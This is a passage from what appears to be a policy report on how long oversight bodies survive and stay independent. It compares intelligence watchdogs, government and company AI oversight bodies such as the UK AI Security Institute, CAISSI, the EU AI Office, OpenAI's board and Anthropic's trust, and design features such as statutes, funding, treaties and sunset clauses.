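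The same brief says the Board must stay in the executive branch because that gives it access to secret information that most members of Congress cannot see. But the appeals court treated the Board's place in the executive branch as a reason why the president controls it. A watchdog that moved to Congress might be safer from dismissal but would probably see less. The Board already has limited means to demand information, since it cannot issue subpoenas itself and has to ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the executive branch.

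The case still appeared to be undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the dismissed members. Even a complete victory might not restore the quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could serve only until January 2026, according to the court order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. If LeBlanc returned, the Board would have two members, LeBlanc and Williams, and would be one short of a quorum.

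### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 to oversee the country's intelligence agencies, and strengthened its powers in 2013. Its members are legislators, but only those the prime minister nominates can serve. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from its reports before publication.

The committee has had the same trouble getting information as its American counterparts. In 2004 Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, helped deliver two Libyan dissidents to Muammar Gaddafi's government. In 2007 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in the secret transfer of prisoners to countries that might torture them. The evidence emerged in September 2011, seven and a half years after MI6 had helped deliver the dissidents, when Gaddafi had fallen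 and researchers found letters in an abandoned office in Tripoli. A second inquiry, published in 2018, found hundreds of cases in which British personnel had continued to work with foreign services that they knew or suspected were mistreating detainees. The committee ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it question many of the officers involved.

The committee also dissolves with Parliament before each general election, and it had no members for roughly five to eight months after each of the four dissolutions between 2015 and 2024. These gaps are shorter than most of the American board's, but a government can still exploit them. In October 2019 the committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics. Johnson did not clear it before the December election, and there was then no committee to publish it until July 2020. The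 government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the new committee, but the members elected Julian Lewis and published the report within a week.

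## AI oversight bodies so far

The oldest public bodies for checking advanced AI date only from November 2023. Governments created most of them by executive decision rather than by statute, so a later government can redirect or close them. Companies set up their own oversight bodies earlier, but those have a worse record.

| Body | Began | Legal basis | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
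| UK AI Security Institute | Nov. 2023 | Decision by ministers | The government |
| US testing center, now CAISSI | Nov. 2023 | Decision by the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary or president |
| EU AI Office | Feb. 2024 | European Commission decision, then the AI Act | European Commission |
| California attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Jan. 2026 | State law SB 53 | Voters or legislature (attorney general); governor (emergency services) |
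| New York office for frontier AI | Due Jan. 2027 | RAISE Act | Governor |
| Google's external ethics council | March 2019 | Company decision | Google |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | 2015, with a company to oversee from 2019 | Nonprofit charter | Its own directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sept. 2023 | Trust agreement and company charter | Trustees, or a large majority of shareholders |

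### The UK AI Security Institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as putting an earlier taskforce on "a permanent footing", but Parliament passed no law to create it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute the job of testing advanced models so that rapid progress would not take the country by surprise, and said it was not a regulator.

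In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. DSIT (2025) announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The research group AI Now objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn toward military and security uses of AI.

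The renaming narrowed the mandate, but there is little sign that it damaged the institute's integrity. Ministers announced the change openly, and the institute kept testing new models for the dangers still within its remit. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* page, part of the official register of public bodies, lists the old institute as closed on February 14, 2025, with "changed name" as the reason. A carelessly compiled dataset could therefore record the renaming as a termination, and under the broadest definitions of termination, the institute lasted 15 months.

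Access to models is a more serious weakness. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't compel a company to share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The institute had kept the same staff, budget and mandate, but a foreign government's request had stopped it from doing its best-known work on the newest American models.

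Britain then began to seek legal powers over AI companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Another was the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. Even with the clause in force, an American company might have to choose between complying with a British inspector and complying with a request from the US president.

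HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, though that count comes from the government's own annual report.

The AI Security Institute has moved into the Cabinet Office, which works closely with the prime minister. Its leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had earlier advised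 Sunak on AI. Nothing public suggests that anyone was forced out, but no statute would have prevented it.

### The US center and its three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out an order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute.

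In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Observers thought the center had changed less than this suggests. FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same". Chris MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the center's core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Slides from NIST (2025) describe the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

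The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the fall of 2026, after Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter for saying "AI" during a nationwide halt to flights. The center's duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

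The center's listed duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gives one small office two jobs that can conflict, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would help any foreign government that wanted to restrict it. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict because it both raised money from drilling and regulated drilling safety.

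The evidence that the center has lost integrity comes from the turnover in its leadership. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then replaced him within days. According to the department, Burns was still going through onboarding when it decided on someone else (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the department had ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios 2026, *Scoop*). NIST's director has also run the center since then.

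In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. By November officials at the center were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics cited there fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

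The move changes little legally, since the commerce secretary already answers to the president. It matters more in practice, because the people who promote American AI would now supervise the people who test it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), the order that sets the administration's policy, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

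The center still publishes methods and some assessments, although ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Khanna's complaint was narrower, about findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's news list includes documents issued under the center's newest name, among them guidance on responding to incidents during training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027. It also has an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August. Outsiders mostly lack the center's findings on the leading American models, which are the findings an oversight body would most need to report.

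The center still tests models, so it isn't dormant. But it has lost two directors in one year, is less independent of the White House, and publishes less than it did. These changes are enough to call its integrity impaired, although nobody has shown that an official changed a test result.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision that took effect in February 2024. The office is part of a Commission department and draws on its budget. Its director is a Commission official whom the Commission can reassign. The office resembles the British and American bodies in these respects.

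The EU AI Office's powers are much stronger because they come from a law. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, required the Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to remove these powers.

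In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act. The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of many products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and companies would get up to 16 more months to comply with the rules for high-risk uses. The Commission described the package as simplification. A coalition of civil society groups called the wider package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Most of the dispute was about the rules, and the office could have kept its integrity under either the existing or the proposed ones.

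The first serious test of the office will be an enforcement decision against a powerful company, particularly an American one whose government objects. The office has had full powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to judge it.

### State enforcement offices

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Voters elect the attorney general, so neither the governor nor the president can dismiss the person who enforces the law. But the governor can dismiss the director of the office that receives the reports.

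An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given California a dedicated board for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state therefore relies on two offices with many other duties. Counting terminated agencies would probably never reveal a failure of AI oversight there, because the attorney general's office would still exist if it stopped bringing AI cases.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require yearly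 independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

The federal government could undo all these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a single statute.

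### Three federal bills

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
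|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended harm to others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

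In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for, at minimum, binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and no override of strong state laws. The FRONTIER Act would fall short of the first requirement. The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond the letter's requirements, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

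The president could almost certainly dismiss the new regulator's head under any of these bills, because after *Slaughter* Congress probably can't protect an official who can block a product. The commerce secretary would also control much of the regulator's budget and staff. The Commerce Department replaced Burns within days and lost Fall in three months, and these bills would give it an office with far more valuable decisions to make. The surviving state laws would offer some protection, since a president can't dismiss state officials.

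### Google's ethics council

Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. The council could advise but had no power over products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met, and said it couldn't function as intended "in the current environment".

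The council lasted nine days. Its critics thought the company had chosen the members badly and given them too little authority. Both criticisms could be true without the council having been captured, because it never made a decision that anyone could have influenced. This is probably the least informative termination in this record, although it is the clearest.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2019 it added a company that could raise money from investors, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The directors' legal duty was to the mission of developing AI to benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. On paper, this was one of the strongest oversight designs at any AI company.

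The board used that power on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also held equity they would soon be able to sell. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

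The two sides still explain the dismissal differently. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review for the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

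The old board may have made a poor decision or explained a good one badly. Either way, it could not enforce its most important power when the staff and the main investor opposed it. The nonprofit survived with the same charter and legal rights, so a record of statutes or closures would not show the failure. The failure also took less than a week, whereas capture of a public agency usually takes years.

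In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. It reversed that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. The restructuring completed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of the corporation and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the corporation's directors must consider only the mission.

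OpenAI presents its restructuring as continued nonprofit control with much more money for charity. Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, expected the control to be illusory. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and a decision to hold back a profitable model would reduce its value. The attorneys general hold no shares and can legally enforce the conditions they negotiated, an outside check that the 2023 board lacked.

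### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023, Anthropic announced a trust that holds a special class of shares. These shares let the trust choose a growing number of the company's directors, including a majority within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The company called the arrangement an experiment and did not yet recommend that others copy it.

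Two of the five original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left within the first year. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026. The trust chose its first board director in May 2024, and by April 2026 its appointees made up a majority of the board.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a safeguard in case the design proves faulty. Critics such as the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had, because the company had not published the exact thresholds.

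The trust has never publicly opposed the company's management. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. The company's policy called for consulting the trust on such changes but gave it no veto. The trustees may have agreed with the change or objected in private. The trust has kept its formal powers and gained the ones it was promised, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would use them in a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

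### Industry influence over AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. The interviews show which channels these experts had noticed by 2024, but not how often any of them worked.

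Political spending has risen a great deal since. OpenAI's federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. The fund soon named a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as a target. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Stigler's theory, which treats an industry as having a single interest, fits this division poorly.

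Lawmaking gives better evidence of capture than spending does, because outsiders can compare drafts of a bill. In August 2024 the sponsor of California's SB 1047 removed a proposed agency division for frontier models and openly credited Anthropic with several of the amendments. This meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the company asked for the change and plausibly caused it. The sponsor called the amendments reasonable, and it is disputed whether the change harmed the public. After heavy lobbying, New York's governor cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million before signing it, but the final deal also added the new enforcement office.

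Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, examined how experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, but the groups' 2025 report *Coded for Privileged Access* found that model developers got separate workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far less opportunity to speak. Meta then refused to sign the finished code, which suggests that the developers did not get everything they wanted.

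People also move between the companies and their overseers. Christiano left Anthropic's trust to become head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves are hard to avoid because so few people are qualified to test frontier models. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers show that these moves can make officials more lenient or stricter, but no one has yet run a comparable study of AI evaluators.

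Dependence on the companies' resources is easier to see. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The lab studies biological threats and does not regulate its donors, but a testing body with the same funding would have trouble criticizing those companies. Companies do sometimes want stronger overseers. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US center more money and support. Such a request alone isn't enough to tell whether a company wants a capable evaluator for the public's sake or because a respected voluntary tester makes binding rules seem less urgent.

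### Counting the body-years

By December 5, 2026, the British and American bodies had each existed for 3.1 years, the EU office for 2.8 and California's arrangements for 0.9. Together, these public bodies had existed for about 9.9 years without a closure, if renaming doesn't count as one. By the 3/N rule, the yearly risk of closure could still be as high as 30%, which would mean a half-life of a little over two years. The bodies are also younger than the ages at which Carpenter and Lewis found US agencies were most likely to close.

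The company bodies add about 11 body-years, 7.7 from OpenAI's board (counted from 2019) and 3.2 from Anthropic's trust. Google's council is the only closure, so the combined rate is one closure in 21 body-years, or 4.8% a year. A single closure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27% a year. A body would have a 98% chance of lasting 20 years at the low end of that range and less than a 1% chance at the high end.

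Rates for the loss of integrity depend on judgments about particular cases. The calculation below stops counting each body at its first failure.

| Failures counted | Body-years | Rate per year | Half-life if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | 17.8 | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Also Google's council | 17.8 | 11% | 6 years |
| Also the US center, from April 2026 | 17.2 | 17% | 4 years |

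Two reasonable decisions about what to count change the estimated half-life threefold, even before accounting for chance. With only two failures, the data are consistent with a true failure rate between about 1% and 40%.

The estimate depends as much on which bodies are included. Nine members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for armed drones. Adding that board, which had lasted about four years, would raise the middle estimate from 11% to 14%. Other company boards have probably faded away without news coverage, and a list drawn from well-known cases will miss them.

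The bodies are also not independent of one another. In the fall of 2026 the White House brought the American center's officials closer to itself and interrupted the British institute's access to new models, so the two longest public records partly reflect one administration's choices.

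## Which design features go with durability

The AI oversight bodies are too young to show which designs last, so founders have to draw on older institutions. The table compares ten features that founders can choose.

| Feature | Main evidence for it | Survival or integrity | Strength | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of amendment | Easily amended constitutions reached age 50 more often | Survival | Moderate, disputed | Presidents have amended away term limits |
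| Broad participation at founding | In democracies, publicly ratified constitutions lasted longer | Survival | Weak | In the most autocratic countries they ended sooner |
| Creation by statute | Agencies created by Congress had about half the yearly risk of abolition | Survival | Moderate | No clear effect among New Deal agencies |
| Fixed terms | Agencies with them reached age 50 slightly more often | Survival | Weak | New presidents still gained control of the labor board in about two years |
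| Party balance | Agencies with party limits were more than twice as likely to reach age 50 | Survival | Weak (23 agencies) | A president who can dismiss members can remove one party's |
| Own funding | Agencies exempt from White House budget review reached age 50 about three times as often | Survival | Moderate | The Office of Technology Assessment had this exemption |
| Removal protection | Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve | Integrity | Weak (cases) | It also shelters officials who side with industry |
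| Treaty anchoring | A European court ruled against Hungary for removing an official early | Integrity | Weak (one main case) | The official did not get the job back |
| Publication duties | The privacy board's report helped end bulk collection of telephone records | Integrity | Weak (cases) | A captured body can publish on schedule |
| Outside group able to enforce the rules | State attorneys general won conditions from OpenAI | Integrity | Weak (cases) | Congress did not stop the dismissal of inspectors general |

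The large-sample studies measure whether institutions survive, while most of the evidence on integrity comes from single cases. Central banks are the main exception, and Binder found almost no link between their legal independence and the political pressure on them. There is therefore much less evidence on how to design a body that stays independent than on how to design one that survives.

### What a treaty adds

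A treaty can put a body's protections beyond the reach of any one government. Hungary tested this in 2011. Its data protection supervisor, András Jóri, had conducted high-profile investigations into the government's handling of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. His six-year term was due to run until September 2014, but parliament replaced his office with a new authority and used the transitional provisions of the new constitution to end his term on December 31, 2011.

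EU law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *The Hungarian Data Protection Authority Was Conceived in Sin* recounts that three Hungarian civil society groups alerted the president of the European Commission. The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). The court held that a country can't use even its constitution to excuse a breach of EU law. Peers (2014) explains the concern behind the ruling, which was that an official who might lose the job early may start to follow the government's wishes in advance.

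The ruling came 27 months after Jóri's removal and less than six months before the term would have ended, and Jóri never returned to office. Hungary had argued that reinstating Jóri would mean dismissing the head of the new authority, who had a nine-year term, and that this would violate the authority's independence. The Commission had more success changing the new law. In January 2012 it objected that the law gave the government too many ways to end the new head's term, and Hungary had amended it by April.

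Treaty bodies tend to last. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 international organizations founded since 1815 and found a median survival time of about 65 years, more than three times the half-life of national constitutions. This measures only survival, and Gray found that many international economic organizations stay open while achieving little.

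A treaty body can also survive a member's departure. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a draft study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), found that a single withdrawal generally does not make an organization more likely to die, though the risk grows with the share of members that leave. When a region's dominant power left, the organization was more likely to survive, and many such powers later returned, often after reforms. But an oversight body that changes its rules to win back its most powerful member may lose some of its integrity even if it survives.

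### Money and staff

Congress can close an agency without repealing its statute. In 1995 the new Republican majority refused to fund the Bureau of Mines and dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The bureau dated from the early twentieth century. Boin and colleagues note in their study of the New Deal agencies that it had survived big changes in the industry and the creation of a rival agency with the same mission.

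A body with its own income avoids yearly budget votes, but someone still controls the income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by President Trump, declined to request money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's draws by almost half.

Having enough money may matter more than where it comes from. US independent agencies with the smallest budgets had about three times the risk of abolition. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, organizations with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 89% lower risk of ending without a successor, depending on the period. Two other results concern how well bodies work rather than whether they survive. Gray found that economic organizations were more likely to be active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some autonomy.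 Agarwal and colleagues found less lenient bank examiners in states that spent more on training. But governments may give more money to the bodies they value, so a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily save one they dislike.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a body or a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The deadline is meant to force a serious review. In the larger study, which covers US independent agencies, a planned expiry was associated with a much higher risk of abolition, while the New Deal study found no clear effect. The two results are compatible because only 11 of the 63 New Deal agencies had a sunset clause, so the estimate for them is consistent with anything from a 31% lower risk to a risk four times as high. The larger study also counts agencies that Congress or the president set up to reach a specific goal, and some of those presumably closed because they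 had reached it.

Boin and colleagues suggest that an expiry date could even protect an agency. Opponents may not bother to attack a body that seems certain to close, and its staff have a strong reason to show they are needed.

Expiry dates look more useful when they apply to the power that a watchdog oversees. Section 702, a US surveillance law, lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches when it renewed the law in 2024. Congress also banned bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, just as the provision behind the program expired. In both cases the intelligence agencies would have lost a power if Congress had done nothing, so the agencies' supporters had to bargain. An expiry date on the watchdog itself helps its opponents, because the watchdog closes if nobody renews it.

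A deadline doesn't guarantee a good review. Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, when the privacy board had no quorum. None of these studies tests a milder rule that requires the legislature to review a body regularly but lets the body continue if the legislature does nothing.

### Flexible constitutions and cautious agencies

Constitutions that are easy to amend seem to last longer, but agencies that change their missions without waiting for legislation are more likely to close. The difference may depend on who approves the change. A legislature or the voters usually amend a constitution, and they could also replace it. An agency that rewrites its own mission acts without the agreement of the politicians who can abolish it. This would also explain why agencies that changed their missions two years after a new law had a much lower risk of closing than usual.

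The advice from research on agencies has changed. In 2010, Boin and colleagues concluded from the New Deal agencies that founders should design for adaptation rather than for survival. Their later study of 142 independent agencies recommended waiting for a clear order before changing an agency's mission. Even agencies that changed their mission in the same year as a new law had almost nine times the usual risk of termination in one model. But agencies that never changed their missions were no safer than the rest.

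A flexible founding treaty may not be enough to make an international organization last. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect on lifespan from exit clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates, though they had expected these to help. Their main estimate for the period since 1945 is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. They also found that organizations that decide by majority vote were more fragile than others for roughly their first decade and more durable afterward. The ability to keep making decisions may therefore help an organization last more than the legal right to rewrite its treaty does.

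An organization can also survive by adapting but still fail at its original purpose. West African states founded the economic community ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies. It achieved little on trade, according to Gray, but moved into security in 1990 and now has what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The region benefited, but an oversight body that survived this way would have left its original job undone.

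A founder could try to get the benefits of flexibility without the risk by requiring the body to propose updates every few years and the legislature to vote on them. The body would then be following an order when it adapted. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and a legislature could use the vote to weaken the body.

### Protection from politicians, exposure to industry

Protection from removal, fixed terms and separate funding restrict what politicians can do to an oversight body, but they don't stop a company from hiring away the body's staff or controlling the information its inspectors need.

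Courts are also better at policing political influence than an examiner's hope of a job in the industry, because political influence can be written into statute. Peers describes two earlier European rulings on data protection authorities that, like the Hungarian case, concerned arrangements set out in statute. Germany lost because it gave parliament too much say over its authorities, and Austria lost because its authority was formally part of the civil service.

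Insulating an oversight body from politics could make industry influence worse. A body with few political allies may look for support among the companies it regulates, as Samuel Huntington thought the Interstate Commerce Commission had done with the railroads. If those companies' fees fund the body, it also has a reason to please the ones that pay the most, which may be part of why state bank examiners were more lenient toward larger banks.

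This mechanism is plausible, but the cases don't show that more political control would have helped. The Minerals Management Service may have neglected safety because politicians wanted drilling revenue, and state bank examiners became more lenient when local unemployment rose. A founder therefore needs some safeguards against politicians and others against industry. A second examiner is a promising safeguard against industry, because Agarwal and colleagues detected the leniency by comparing two regulators' ratings. The second examiner has to provide a real second opinion, though, because supervision became more lenient when the two regulators took turns.

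### When protection preserves a captured body

Rules that make officials hard to remove also protect those whom a government appointed for their loyalty. Viktor Orbán lost power in Hungary in April 2026 after 16 years. In June, *Operation Fegefeuer* (Tschinderle, 2026) reported that many of his protégés had kept their posts.

Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had a constitutional majority that let his government move quickly to dismantle Orbán's system, according to a commentary by the Warsaw research center OSW (*Magyar's first 100 days in office*, 2026). Magyar moved against President Tamás Sulyok and Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court. Jaraczewski (*Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, 2026) calls their dismissal perilous but necessary. Hanson (*Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, 2026) reports broad public support for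 the reversal and analysts' warnings of a backlash. In November Magyar said the governing party would approve a new chief prosecutor, which The Straits Times (*Hungary's governing party backs nominee for chief prosecutor*, 2026) describes as a significant step in reshaping public institutions.

Jóri's removal in 2011 and the dismissals of 2026 had very different aims, but both depended on a majority large enough to change the constitution. A rule strong enough to prevent Jóri's removal would probably have prevented the later dismissals too. With an ordinary majority, Magyar might have had to wait years for some officials' terms to expire.

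Staggered terms involve the same trade-off. If a board has five members with nine-year terms and one seat opens every 1.8 years, a new government needs between 3.6 and 5.4 years to appoint a majority. This delay protects the public when the board is sound and the government is hostile, but it also keeps a board captured by the previous government in place for longer.

Boin and colleagues also worry that if founders could make an agency impossible to close, later legislatures could no longer credibly threaten to close it, and the agency would have less reason to adapt or serve the public.

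### Does the design deserve the credit?

Stable societies may choose certain designs more often than unstable ones do. If so, the designs will appear to work even if they have no effect.

Suppose there are 200 countries, and the main parties trust one another in 100 of them and are hostile in the other 100. Whatever their amendment rules, 60% of constitutions last 50 years in the trusting countries and 10% do in the hostile ones. Easy amendment is the choice of 80 trusting countries and 20 hostile ones.

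| | Trusting countries | Hostile countries | Lasted 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to amend | 48 of 80 lasted | 2 of 20 lasted | 50% |
| Hard to amend | 12 of 20 lasted | 8 of 80 lasted | 20% |

Easy amendment appears to raise survival from 20% to 50%, although it has no effect in either group. A researcher could see this by comparing cases with similar levels of trust, but Elkins and colleagues had no measure of trust.

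The bias can also run the other way. If countries with meddling governments pass the strictest central bank laws, those laws will look useless even if they prevent some interference.

Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that major powers may invest in the organizations they intend to keep, in which case a large staff would be a sign of support rather than a cause of survival. They show that large staffs and survival go together but don't try to settle why. They can answer one version of the objection, that old organizations had more time to grow, because most of the organizations they studied stayed on the same side of the 50-staff line throughout their lives.

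Better tests compare bodies founded in similar circumstances, as the New Deal study did. Its results were less clear-cut than Lewis's, and creation by statute had no clear effect. Among the independent agencies, where founding conditions varied more, each step down a four-step scale from an act of Congress to a departmental order raised the risk of abolition by 57%. Some of that difference may reflect the support an agency needed to get through Congress.

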